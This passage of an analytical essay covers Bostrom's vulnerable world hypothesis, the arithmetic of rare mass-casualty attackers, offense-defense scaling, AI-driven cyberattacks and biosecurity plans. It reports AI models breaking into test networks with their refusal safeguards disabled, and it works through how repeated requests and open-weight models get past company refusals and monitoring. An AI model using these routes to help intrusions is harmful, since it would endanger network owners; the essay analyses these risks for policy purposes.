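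In *Anarcho-Capitalism*, a reply to the critic Rodrigo Coelho, Caplan thinks it fanciful that private individuals would build nuclear weapons, and expects that protection agencies would probably arrest anyone who tried. To do this reliably, the agencies would have to inspect people who were not their clients and had not yet harmed anyone, and stop any agency from sheltering a suspect. Agencies that could together do this to anyone would be an enforcer of last resort. If one agency already had a bomb, the others could neither take over that agency nor safely compel it.

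### A person no agency will insure

Some market anarchists would rely on insurance to control dangerous people. *Chaos Theory* (Murphy, 2010) describes insurers that guarantee their clients' good behavior and pay the victims if a client steals or kills. Someone without a policy would struggle to get a full-time job or a bank loan and would be kept out of many neighborhoods.

Suppose an insurer believes a man has a 1 percent chance of killing someone this year, and that it would have to pay $5 million if he did. It would need to charge him at least $50,000. Murphy proposes that the man live in a secure building under close watch. If that cut the risk to 0.01 percent, the expected cost would be $500 plus his lodging. Such buildings would compete for residents, so he could leave one where the guards beat him, but only for another that his insurer approved.

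This might work for someone who wants a job and a normal life. A person who wants neither could refuse the offer and stay on his own land. Friedman's agencies claim no rights over non-clients except the right to defend their clients against them. They could warn the neighbors and watch his gate, but they would have trouble justifying a search before they had evidence of an attack. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, lived in a cabin on his own land in Montana, mostly without a job. Between 1978 and 1995, his homemade bombs killed three people and injured 23.

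## What changes when a few people can kill millions?

Kaczynski had a doctorate in mathematics and wanted industrial society to collapse, but his homemade bombs could not cause that. A society can survive someone like him, with or without a state. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would happen if such people could get something far more destructive.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

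### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had called getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Fortunately, a nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal.

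In Bostrom's imagined history, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep his discovery secret without telling them what it is. If the US government bans nuclear physics, the students and professors who lose their field will wonder why, and some will work it out. Foreign scientists will make the discovery themselves. The government can confiscate batteries and window panes, but broken glass is everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, officials raid homes and execute people for owning the wrong materials after a few cities have burned. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

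The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is the material, which nobody knew in advance. Energy is not the obstacle, as the physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He calculates that buying the energy of a one-kiloton explosion as electricity would cost about $50,000, while by one estimate a large American bomb costs only about $8,000 per kiloton.

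### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that over 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
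- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states see their vital security at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people, so reaching that threshold would take more than a hundred attacks that each killed ten million, or a single attack that spread by itself.

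Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Bostrom's label | Who does the damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | a few people with very unusual motives | easy nukes |
| Type 2a | powerful actors, usually states, with ordinary motives | nuclear rivals who would each be safe if they struck first |
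| Type 2b | a great many people who each do a little harm | a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
| Type 0 | people who believe that what they are doing is safe | a physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The last type is more plausible than its example. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

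Better policing inside each country matters most against individuals and small groups. It would do little about states that are tempted to strike first, a danger that Bostrom thinks calls for strong global governance. A more destructive attack can threaten civilization even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If five such people could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects somebody would destroy civilization within a few years.

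### Why Bostrom rejects milder remedies

One remedy is to stop inventing dangerous things. Bostrom supports stopping work on particular technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which could make bombs easier to build. But nobody can avoid every dangerous technology without knowing in advance which ones they are, and ending all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones can delay the danger, but this fails if destruction still has the advantage over protection once both kinds of technology are mature.

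Another remedy is to change what people want. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether destroying civilization with a new technology would take one attacker or thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three factors of ten, the chance of this is (log₁₀2)/3, or about 10 percent. Across six factors of ten, it is about 5 percent.

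Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual even if the police are certain to catch every attacker.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Suppose that N people are able to carry out a catastrophic attack. Each has a chance p of trying in a given year, and an attempt succeeds with probability s. One person fails to cause a catastrophe with probability 1 − ps, so if people act independently, all N fail with probability (1 − ps)^N. When ps is small this is very close to exp(−Nps), and the chance of at least one success in a year is

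1 − exp(−Nps).

The table takes p as one in a million and s as 0.1.

| Capable people (N) | Successful attacks expected per year (Nps) | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 39% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | nearly 100% |

Between the first row and the last, the number of people with the means rises a thousandfold. This makes a remote danger likely, even though nobody becomes more violent.

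Judging by the formula, Bostrom also seems too pessimistic in some cases about how much changing motives would help. With 10,000 capable people, halving p halves the yearly risk. With 10 million, it cuts the risk from 63 percent to 39 percent. Halving p makes almost no difference to the risk only at around 100 million people, because several attacks would succeed every year anyway.

The physician John Sotos made a similar calculation for whole civilizations in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). In his model, E is the number of actors who can end civilization, and P is the yearly chance that each of them does so. The chance that a civilization survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), which gives a median lifetime of about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos estimates that E is about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia.

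Biotechnology could make E much larger. Sotos searched a database of medical papers for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If 180,000 people had the means, and each had a one in ten million chance of using them in a given year, the median lifetime would be 39 years. Growth in E shortens the median lifetime. If it would be 600 years with a constant E, it falls to about 190 when E grows by 1 percent a year.

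An author of five genetics papers may not be able to end civilization, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms. The model also has no separate term for failed attacks, since every attack in it ends civilization. Good defenses would reduce E, but Sotos calls it a truism that defense generally lags behind offense. Whether it does is one of the main points in dispute.

An earlier model by the mathematician Joshua Cooper put the mean time to extinction at 8,000 years, even with ten billion people who could each release an engineered disease. But Cooper counted humanity as extinct only when fewer than 4,000 people were left. Those 8,000 years would include many plagues that each killed about half of everyone alive.

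These models treat p, the chance that a capable person attacks in a given year, as known. Suppose instead that p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but with 1 million capable people the risk of an attack that year falls from about 63 percent to about 43 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that p is zero and nobody attacks. Uncertainty about human motives therefore makes the forecast somewhat less bleak, though still very bad.

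### How quickly N could grow

More people become capable of killing millions when tasks that needed rare expertise become cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tracked AI costs on five tests of mathematics, science and games in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They estimate that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

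At that rate, expert reasoning that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year, $5,900 in two years and $455 in three. A hobbyist could then afford a project that once only a government could. Access also spreads quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a home graphics card a year or less behind the leading models.

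It is uncertain how fast the price of reasoning falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of about 24-fold a year for one mathematics test and 3-fold for another. Roodman and Bye also found that the fall slows, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about 5-fold two years later. More importantly, cheap reasoning replaces only the reasoning in an attack. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and N grows only as fast as the scarcest of these allows.

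### Why compensation fails

Private-law systems, and much of the law in modern states, rely on making wrongdoers pay. A person with $1 million who causes $10 trillion of harm is what lawyers call judgment-proof, because they can pay only one ten-millionth of it.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people take too little care when the harm they might cause exceeds what they own. Suppose the owner of a laboratory can spend $50,000 to remove a one in a million chance of a $10 trillion accident. Society gains $10 million on average from the precaution. The owner has only $1 million to lose, so he gains one dollar on average and will not buy it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives even an owner who wishes nobody harm little reason to take the precaution.

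One answer is to require people to hold enough assets or insurance before they start a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve care but may also shut out people with little money, even when their work is worth doing. Compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if the insurer can see how careful they are, but can otherwise make them less careful. For the largest harms, the insurer would be judgment-proof too, because it couldn't pay a claim of ten trillion dollars, which is about a third of what the United States produces in a year. Murphy's insurers, who would have to pay for their clients' killings, could price the risk of one murder much more credibly than the risk of ten million.

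The alternative to liability is to set safety rules in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compares the two methods on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they will actually face a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. For mass destruction, the second and third points strongly favor rules, because injurers cannot pay and may be dead or impossible to identify. The first point can favor liability, because a biologist often understands an experiment better than an inspector does.

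Shavell's theory is mainly about carelessness. Someone who wants to kill millions will ignore a safety rule as readily as the threat of a lawsuit, so the rule helps only if somebody checks that people follow it.

### When may people ban an act before it does harm?

Checking means interfering with people who have not hurt anyone. Nozick, who wanted a minimal state, took up this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asked why people shouldn't be free to do anything to others as long as they compensate them afterward. Part of his answer was that everyone would live in fear. If strangers could break anyone's arm as long as they paid the victim, people who were never attacked would still be afraid and would get no compensation for it. Compensation is also impossible when the victim dies.

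Nozick therefore allowed people to ban acts that are too risky, provided they compensate those the ban disadvantages. If they forbid an epileptic to drive, they owe him help getting around, but they owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on passersby.

Nozick gave no figure for how much risk is too much, and small probabilities are hard to judge when the harm is enormous. In the table above, each capable person has a one in ten million chance of carrying out a successful attack each year. If an attack kills ten million people, each capable person accounts for one expected death a year, the same as someone who kills one person every year, although nearly all capable people will never hurt anybody. Nozick was also wary of banning innocent acts merely because the person might later decide to do wrong, and buying laboratory equipment is usually innocent.

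Nozick thought states were not the only ones with the right to ban risky acts, so several protection agencies could each search for dangerous weapons and compensate innocent people for the trouble. Suppose that among 10 million capable people, ten will try to attack this year, and that one agency, with 1 percent of the clients, refuses to allow searches. If the ten are spread evenly and the searches always work, the yearly risk falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent. If all ten join the agency that refuses, the risk returns to 63 percent. The other agencies then have to compel that agency to allow searches or accept the danger. Bostrom makes the same argument about countries. If a single release of a disease could kill billions, he thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave its citizens unmonitored.

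This is probably the best argument for an enforcer of last resort. Ordinary order survives a few holdouts, but efforts to prevent attacks that could kill millions might not. The argument depends on s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, staying high. If better defenses made nearly every attempt fail, the holdout agency would matter much less.

### How many people want mass death?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. This is his judgment about the variety of human character, not a measurement.

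The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a group with both the wish and the resources to kill large numbers of people. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, property worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and trained scientists. Its members tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. Their attacks with sarin, a nerve gas, killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

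Aum shows that wealthy, educated people can unite around mass murder, so nobody can assume that p is zero among skilled people. It also shows how low s could be in the 1990s, since a rich organization worked for years and killed fewer people than one man can kill with a truck. Japan had an enforcer of last resort the whole time. The police could have overpowered the sect whenever they chose, but they raided its compounds only after the subway attack.

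Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both groups would probably have used them. But al-Qaeda wanted to win a political struggle, so it had some reason not to kill everyone. People willing to kill a city's population are probably much more common than people willing to kill everyone.

Airline pilots offer a rough check on p, because each of them could kill a hundred people or more on almost any working day. Since 1980, investigators have concluded or strongly suspected that a pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in about half a dozen cases. If around 200,000 airline pilots were working at any one time, that is a little under one crash per million pilots per year. So p = one in a million is not absurd for killing a hundred strangers, even among people who have passed medical checks. Most of these pilots seem to have wanted mainly to die, so the rate for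 killing a million people could be far lower.

The rate can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues that totalitarian rule adds people to the apocalyptic residual, which is not a fixed group. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He concludes that people should oppose totalitarianism partly to keep the residual small, and warns that heavier surveillance could radicalize people. A novel is weak evidence, and neither Asahara nor Kaczynski grew up under totalitarian rule. Still, Ćirković is right that p may depend on how governments treat people, so a policy that lowers s could raise p.

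### Is there a black ball at all?

Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see anyone present data showing a rise in harm from guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg reckoned that a nuclear weapon is about as lethal per dollar as an assault rifle, and that heavy weapons need large support teams.

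This is a serious objection to the view that the danger has been climbing for centuries, but we can infer less from it about the future. Suppose that N starts at 10,000 and doubles every year, with p and s as in the table. There is an 88 percent chance that the first seven years pass without a catastrophe, in which case the record would show no trend. The chance of at least one catastrophe by the end of the tenth year is 64 percent. Hanson's evidence also predates the fall in prices that Roodman and Bye measured. But we would also expect a quiet record if there were no danger, so it cannot support Bostrom's view.

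Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme scenarios are reasons for more government, but others, such as a world government that nobody can remove, are reasons for less, and he sees no good way to weigh them against each other. He complains that Bostrom looks harder for new benefits of strong governance than for new dangers. Bostrom says that he leaves most of the dangers aside.

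Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously but doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that such a technology is extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as weak as it is now. He treats the two as ends of a range. He thinks most people assume a friendly world without arguing for it. They might be wrong, as Admiral William Leahy was when he said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

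Other critics reject the urn metaphor. Ćirković objects that people do not draw inventions blindly, because engineers build each technology on related ones. He argues that researchers could map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls and leave them in the urn, much as a good mechanic can find the fault in a car without knowing every part. Bostrom partly agrees, and suggests imagining that a ball's texture gives some clue to its color and that strings tie some balls to others.

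A map would help people decide what to avoid, but it would also show attackers where to look. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out the design. The map-makers would face Szilard's problem, since they could not warn people about a black ball without revealing something about it.

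Nielsen's own criticism of the urn is that no ball has a fixed color. He once thought that physics and the existing level of technology determined whether a cheap recipe for catastrophe exists, but came to see that it also depends on other facts about the world. A disease that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings, firefighters and safety laws. Whether an invention is a black ball therefore depends partly on the defenses people have built before it arrives.

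## When a technology spreads, do attackers or defenders gain more?

When a technology becomes cheap, attackers and defenders usually both get more of it. A program that finds flaws in software can help a thief break in or help the software's maker fix the flaws first. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines which side gains more when both invest more.

### How the balance changes with spending

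Garfinkel and Dafoe write an attacker's expected success as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. This is a more general contest success function than Hirshleifer's, which depends only on the ratio of A to D. Doubling both investments can therefore change the outcome under F(A, D), but not under Hirshleifer's formula.

They measure the balance in two ways. *Success-from-a-ratio* is how well an attacker does when the defender invests R times as much:

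F(D/R, D)

*Ratio-for-success* is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker some chosen level of success, S*:

D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

A higher number means attacking is easier. Both measures depend on D, so attackers may have the advantage at one level of spending but not at another.

Suppose a border wall has ten gates, and at most 100 attackers can fight at each. Every defender stops two attackers. The defenders do not know which gates the attackers will choose, so they spread out evenly, while the attackers send 100 soldiers each to as many gates as they can.

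| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each gate | Gates attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 120 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

As both armies grow, the attackers gain at first because they can overwhelm thinly guarded gates. The defenders gain once they have enough soldiers at every gate. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive. Their example is France's Maginot Line, which did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany invaded around it in 1940. They think France might have done notably better if both countries had invested twice as much.

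The same thing happens with software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them separately and at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. If A and D are the numbers of flaws that the two sides have the capacity to find, the attacker ends up with an average of

min(A, N) × (N − min(D, N))/N

flaws that the defender has missed. The table takes N as 100.

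| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one that the defender missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | impossible |

Defenders gain the advantage eventually, but very late. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 99, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of having found the one the defender missed. If one flaw were enough to cause a disaster, an attack's chance of success would hardly fall until the defender had found nearly all of them.

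### When more spending doesn't help the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, but achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

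Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. Both miss 4 percent of the time. If an enemy fires ten missiles, an average of 0.4 get through. If it fires 1,000, an average of 40 get through, even though the ship still fires two interceptors at each missile. The ship cannot fill the air around it with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think defenders have a better chance of filling the air with drones, which can hover, coordinate closely and each stop several attackers.

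Software can fail the same condition if programmers keep adding flaws, a possibility the simple model excludes. Suppose they add 20 a month. If defenders find 10 percent of the existing flaws each month, the total settles at about 200. If they find half, it settles at about 40. To get the total close to zero, defenders have to find flaws before the software is released.

Defenders do better if both sides find the same flaws. If each side finds 50 of 100 flaws at random, the attacker is left with about 25 that the defender missed, but if both find the same 50, the attacker is left with none. Automated tools may make such overlap more common, so Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the tools' short-term effect ambiguous. In the long term, they expect defenders to win if the tools can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

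### More than one balance

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, argues that each offense-defense balance is specific to an attacker, a defender and an objective, so there is no single balance to shift. In its main example, a country called Countryland must spend three times as much as mountainous Nationplace to seize half of Nationplace's territory. To seize all of it, Countryland might need to spend only as much as Nationplace, because Nationplace has too few people to defend the whole country.

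The calculation is more complicated when either country might attack. Suppose Countryland would have to spend three times as much to seize half of Nationplace as Nationplace would to stop it, so the ratio of attack costs to defense costs is 3:1. Nationplace has built its army for attack, and can seize half of Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would need to spend to stop it, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 3 × 1/6, or 1/2. A product below 1 means that both countries get better value from attacking than from defending, even though Nationplace is hard to invade.

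Countryland then builds walls that change the second ratio to 1:1 and raise the product to 3. But a third country, Stateground, has biological weapons that it has never used on Countryland for fear that the disease would spread back. The walls remove that fear, so a defense against one enemy encourages an attack by another. The Course Correct concludes that "peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation". Countryland might have been safer if it had allied with Stateground.

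The story is contrived, since a wall that stops an army may not stop travelers carrying a disease, as the essay partly concedes. But its point is sound. A country with a good missile shield has less reason to fear retaliation, so its rivals may see the shield as preparation for an attack. Anyone who wants to speed up defensive technology, as Buterin does, has to ask how it will change each country's incentives.

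This criticism applies much less to lone attackers. The Course Correct accepts that it makes sense to treat one side as always the defender in a case like lone-wolf bioterrorism. A hospital that fixes its software gains no ability to attack anyone. The essay also presents the case for defense fairly. Nobody can safely learn about a catastrophic technology by trial and error, and rules about who may use it are hard to enforce, but attackers are much less likely to succeed if everyone already has good vaccines and secure computers.

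There are also good reasons to expect defense to win eventually in software. The maker sees the code first, can test it before release, and can send one fix to millions of machines. Once a flaw is fixed, an attacker has to find another. But these advantages only help if people use them, and recent experience with AI shows that people use them unevenly.

### AI and attacks on computer networks

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, by letting them watch more systems and respond faster. It gave three reasons this might change.

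AI could help cyberattackers more than defenders for three reasons. First, attackers can spend less. If using the best AI to check one system costs $1,000, a company with 1,000 systems needs $1 million to check them all, while an attacker can pick one and spend $1,000. Second, AI could make attacks faster. Sophisticated attacks have required months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which helps explain why they played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. AI that carried out whole attacks would remove that obstacle. Third, attackers may be able to use less reliable AI, because a thief may accept damage that a hospital cannot risk, such as a program shutting down the wrong machine.

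CNAS's description of AI's ability to carry out attacks alone as nascent was out of date just over a year later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. AISI reported that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

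| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At $168 each, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 such attempts. But AISI had turned off the safeguards that make the models refuse to help with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier.

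Criminals have mostly used weaker models against weaker targets. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had found, by 24 November, that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. This was largely because attackers could combine widely available tools with cheap open models or resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than those by people alone, but exploited no new kind of weakness. They were easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that this might not last. It said that good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

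This only partly fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, in which attackers win by finding flaws that defenders don't know about. The attackers the NCSC saw won mainly because owners had not dealt with known weaknesses. Cheap AI made it practical to search for all those neglected systems, including ones that nobody would previously have bothered to attack.

David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet reliable enough to run on their own. His view supports CNAS's third reason.

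### Proofs instead of searches

Defenders can sometimes avoid the race to find flaws by proving that a kind of flaw is absent. A proof covers every possible input within its limits, including inputs that no tester would think to try. People have long been able to write such proofs, but doing so took experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, had Claude write them for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had escaped notice for years.

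In the example with 100 flaws, a proof moves the defender straight to the bottom row of the table for the flaws it covers. An attacker with a thousand times the budget would still find none of them. Such proofs are probably the best evidence that defense can win in software, because the defender no longer has to search faster than the attacker.

However, the proofs cover much less than each full library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that programs started from 239 specified entry points will not crash or make certain errors, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one kind of computer. They do not cover other parts of the libraries, mistakes in how a company sets up its network, or an employee who gives away a password, so a company that used only proven software could still be easy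 to rob.

### Who did the defending

Software vendors did much of the defensive work by fixing flaws in their products. At the start of November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws, so vendors seem to have been keeping up fairly well, at least for a time.

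Owners were the weak point, because a vendor's fix protects only those who install it. If 1,000 companies use a program and 95 percent of them install a fix promptly, 50 remain exposed, and an attacker with cheap AI can look for all 50. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations open to attack. After the Zero Energy result, the agency advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

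States mostly tested, warned and advised. AISI measured what the models could do, and the NCSC helped design the test and told owners how to respond. Neither fixed the owners' computers. In this respect computer security is already a polycentric order, in which thousands of vendors and owners make their own decisions. But they do so in countries with courts and police, so their record does not show how well they would do in anarchy. They can also recover from many attacks by restoring their data, so their record is better evidence about everyday order than about rare catastrophes.

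AI companies acted as defenders by deciding what their models would refuse to do. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that in the company's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with Astra, someone who made ten requests would have a 59 percent chance of getting help at least once if each request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success. OpenAI also monitors users and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk, which should make repeated attempts harder.

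A company can do this only while people use the model on its computers. Once somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, people can run that model without the company's monitoring. AISI found in 2026 that the best open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that open models might not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If open models caught up with it at the same pace, then between about March and June 2027 anyone could download a model as good at breaking into networks.

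## Can defense win against engineered disease?

Nobody can update people's immune systems as quickly as a company can update its software, because a new vaccine takes months to develop and make and then has to reach each person separately. Meanwhile, the virus or bacterium keeps copying itself.

### Why biology seems to favor attackers

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, compared biological attack and defense in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025). They identified five asymmetries, four of which favor attackers, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a summary on Stephen Turner's blog.

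Speed favors attackers, because a pathogen spreads exponentially while defenders have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Cost favors them too. Even at $10 a dose, a vaccine for 8 billion people would cost $80 billion, and stockpiles and trained staff cost money in years when nobody attacks. Attackers can also choose any of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a modified one, and decide when and where to use it, while defenders have to be ready for all of them everywhere. Finally, attackers can fail repeatedly and still succeed. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of working, 14 attempts have a slightly better than even chance of producing at least one success.

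Defenders have better access to tools and knowledge because governments, universities and drug companies have large budgets and can work openly, while attackers have to hide. But this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to obtain. Aveggio and colleagues conclude that offense currently has a distinct advantage in biology.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's point about failure is right about preventing attacks but too pessimistic about stopping an outbreak. An epidemic shrinks once each sick person infects fewer than one other person on average. If a sick person would normally infect R others, defenders have to block more than 1 − 1/R of those infections. That is 67 percent when R is 3 and 93 percent when R is 15, roughly the figure for measles. Defenders can therefore miss many infections and still end an epidemic, whereas in the software example one missed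 flaw could be enough for a disaster.

### The Four Pillars

The most detailed case for defense is a 2025 plan called the Four Pillars, one of the strategies behind Scharfman and Strahle's *Biosecurity Strategy* (2026). It starts from the fact that every pathogen has to get into a body to do harm, and has to spread widely to cause a catastrophe. Defenders can therefore block and detect pathogens without guessing in advance which one an attacker will choose. The plan has four parts:

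- respirators that keep essential workers from breathing in the pathogen
- "biohardened" buildings, in which filters, ultraviolet light or germ-killing vapors clean the air
- constant testing for any pathogen that is spreading, including unknown ones
- medicines that scientists develop quickly once they have identified the threat

The plan's supporters think the first three could be working by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The case for medicines is more speculative, resting on a hunch that anything able to copy itself must contain complicated machinery, and that some simple molecule can always disable it. If so, a defender who could cheaply mass-produce any molecule could make a drug against any pathogen. But someone would first have to find the right molecule, and until then the other three pillars would have to keep people alive and factories running.

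### What masks can do

The plan favors elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. A good one lets through at most 1 percent of airborne particles, for a protection factor of 100. If an infected person's mask also filters the air he breathes out, another wearer gets 1 percent of 1 percent of the exposure, a 10,000-fold reduction.

By the plan's estimate, a person with measles in a typical workplace infects at most about one other person every four minutes. If masks slowed transmission 10,000-fold, infecting one person would take at least about 40,000 minutes, or 28 days, of continuous contact.

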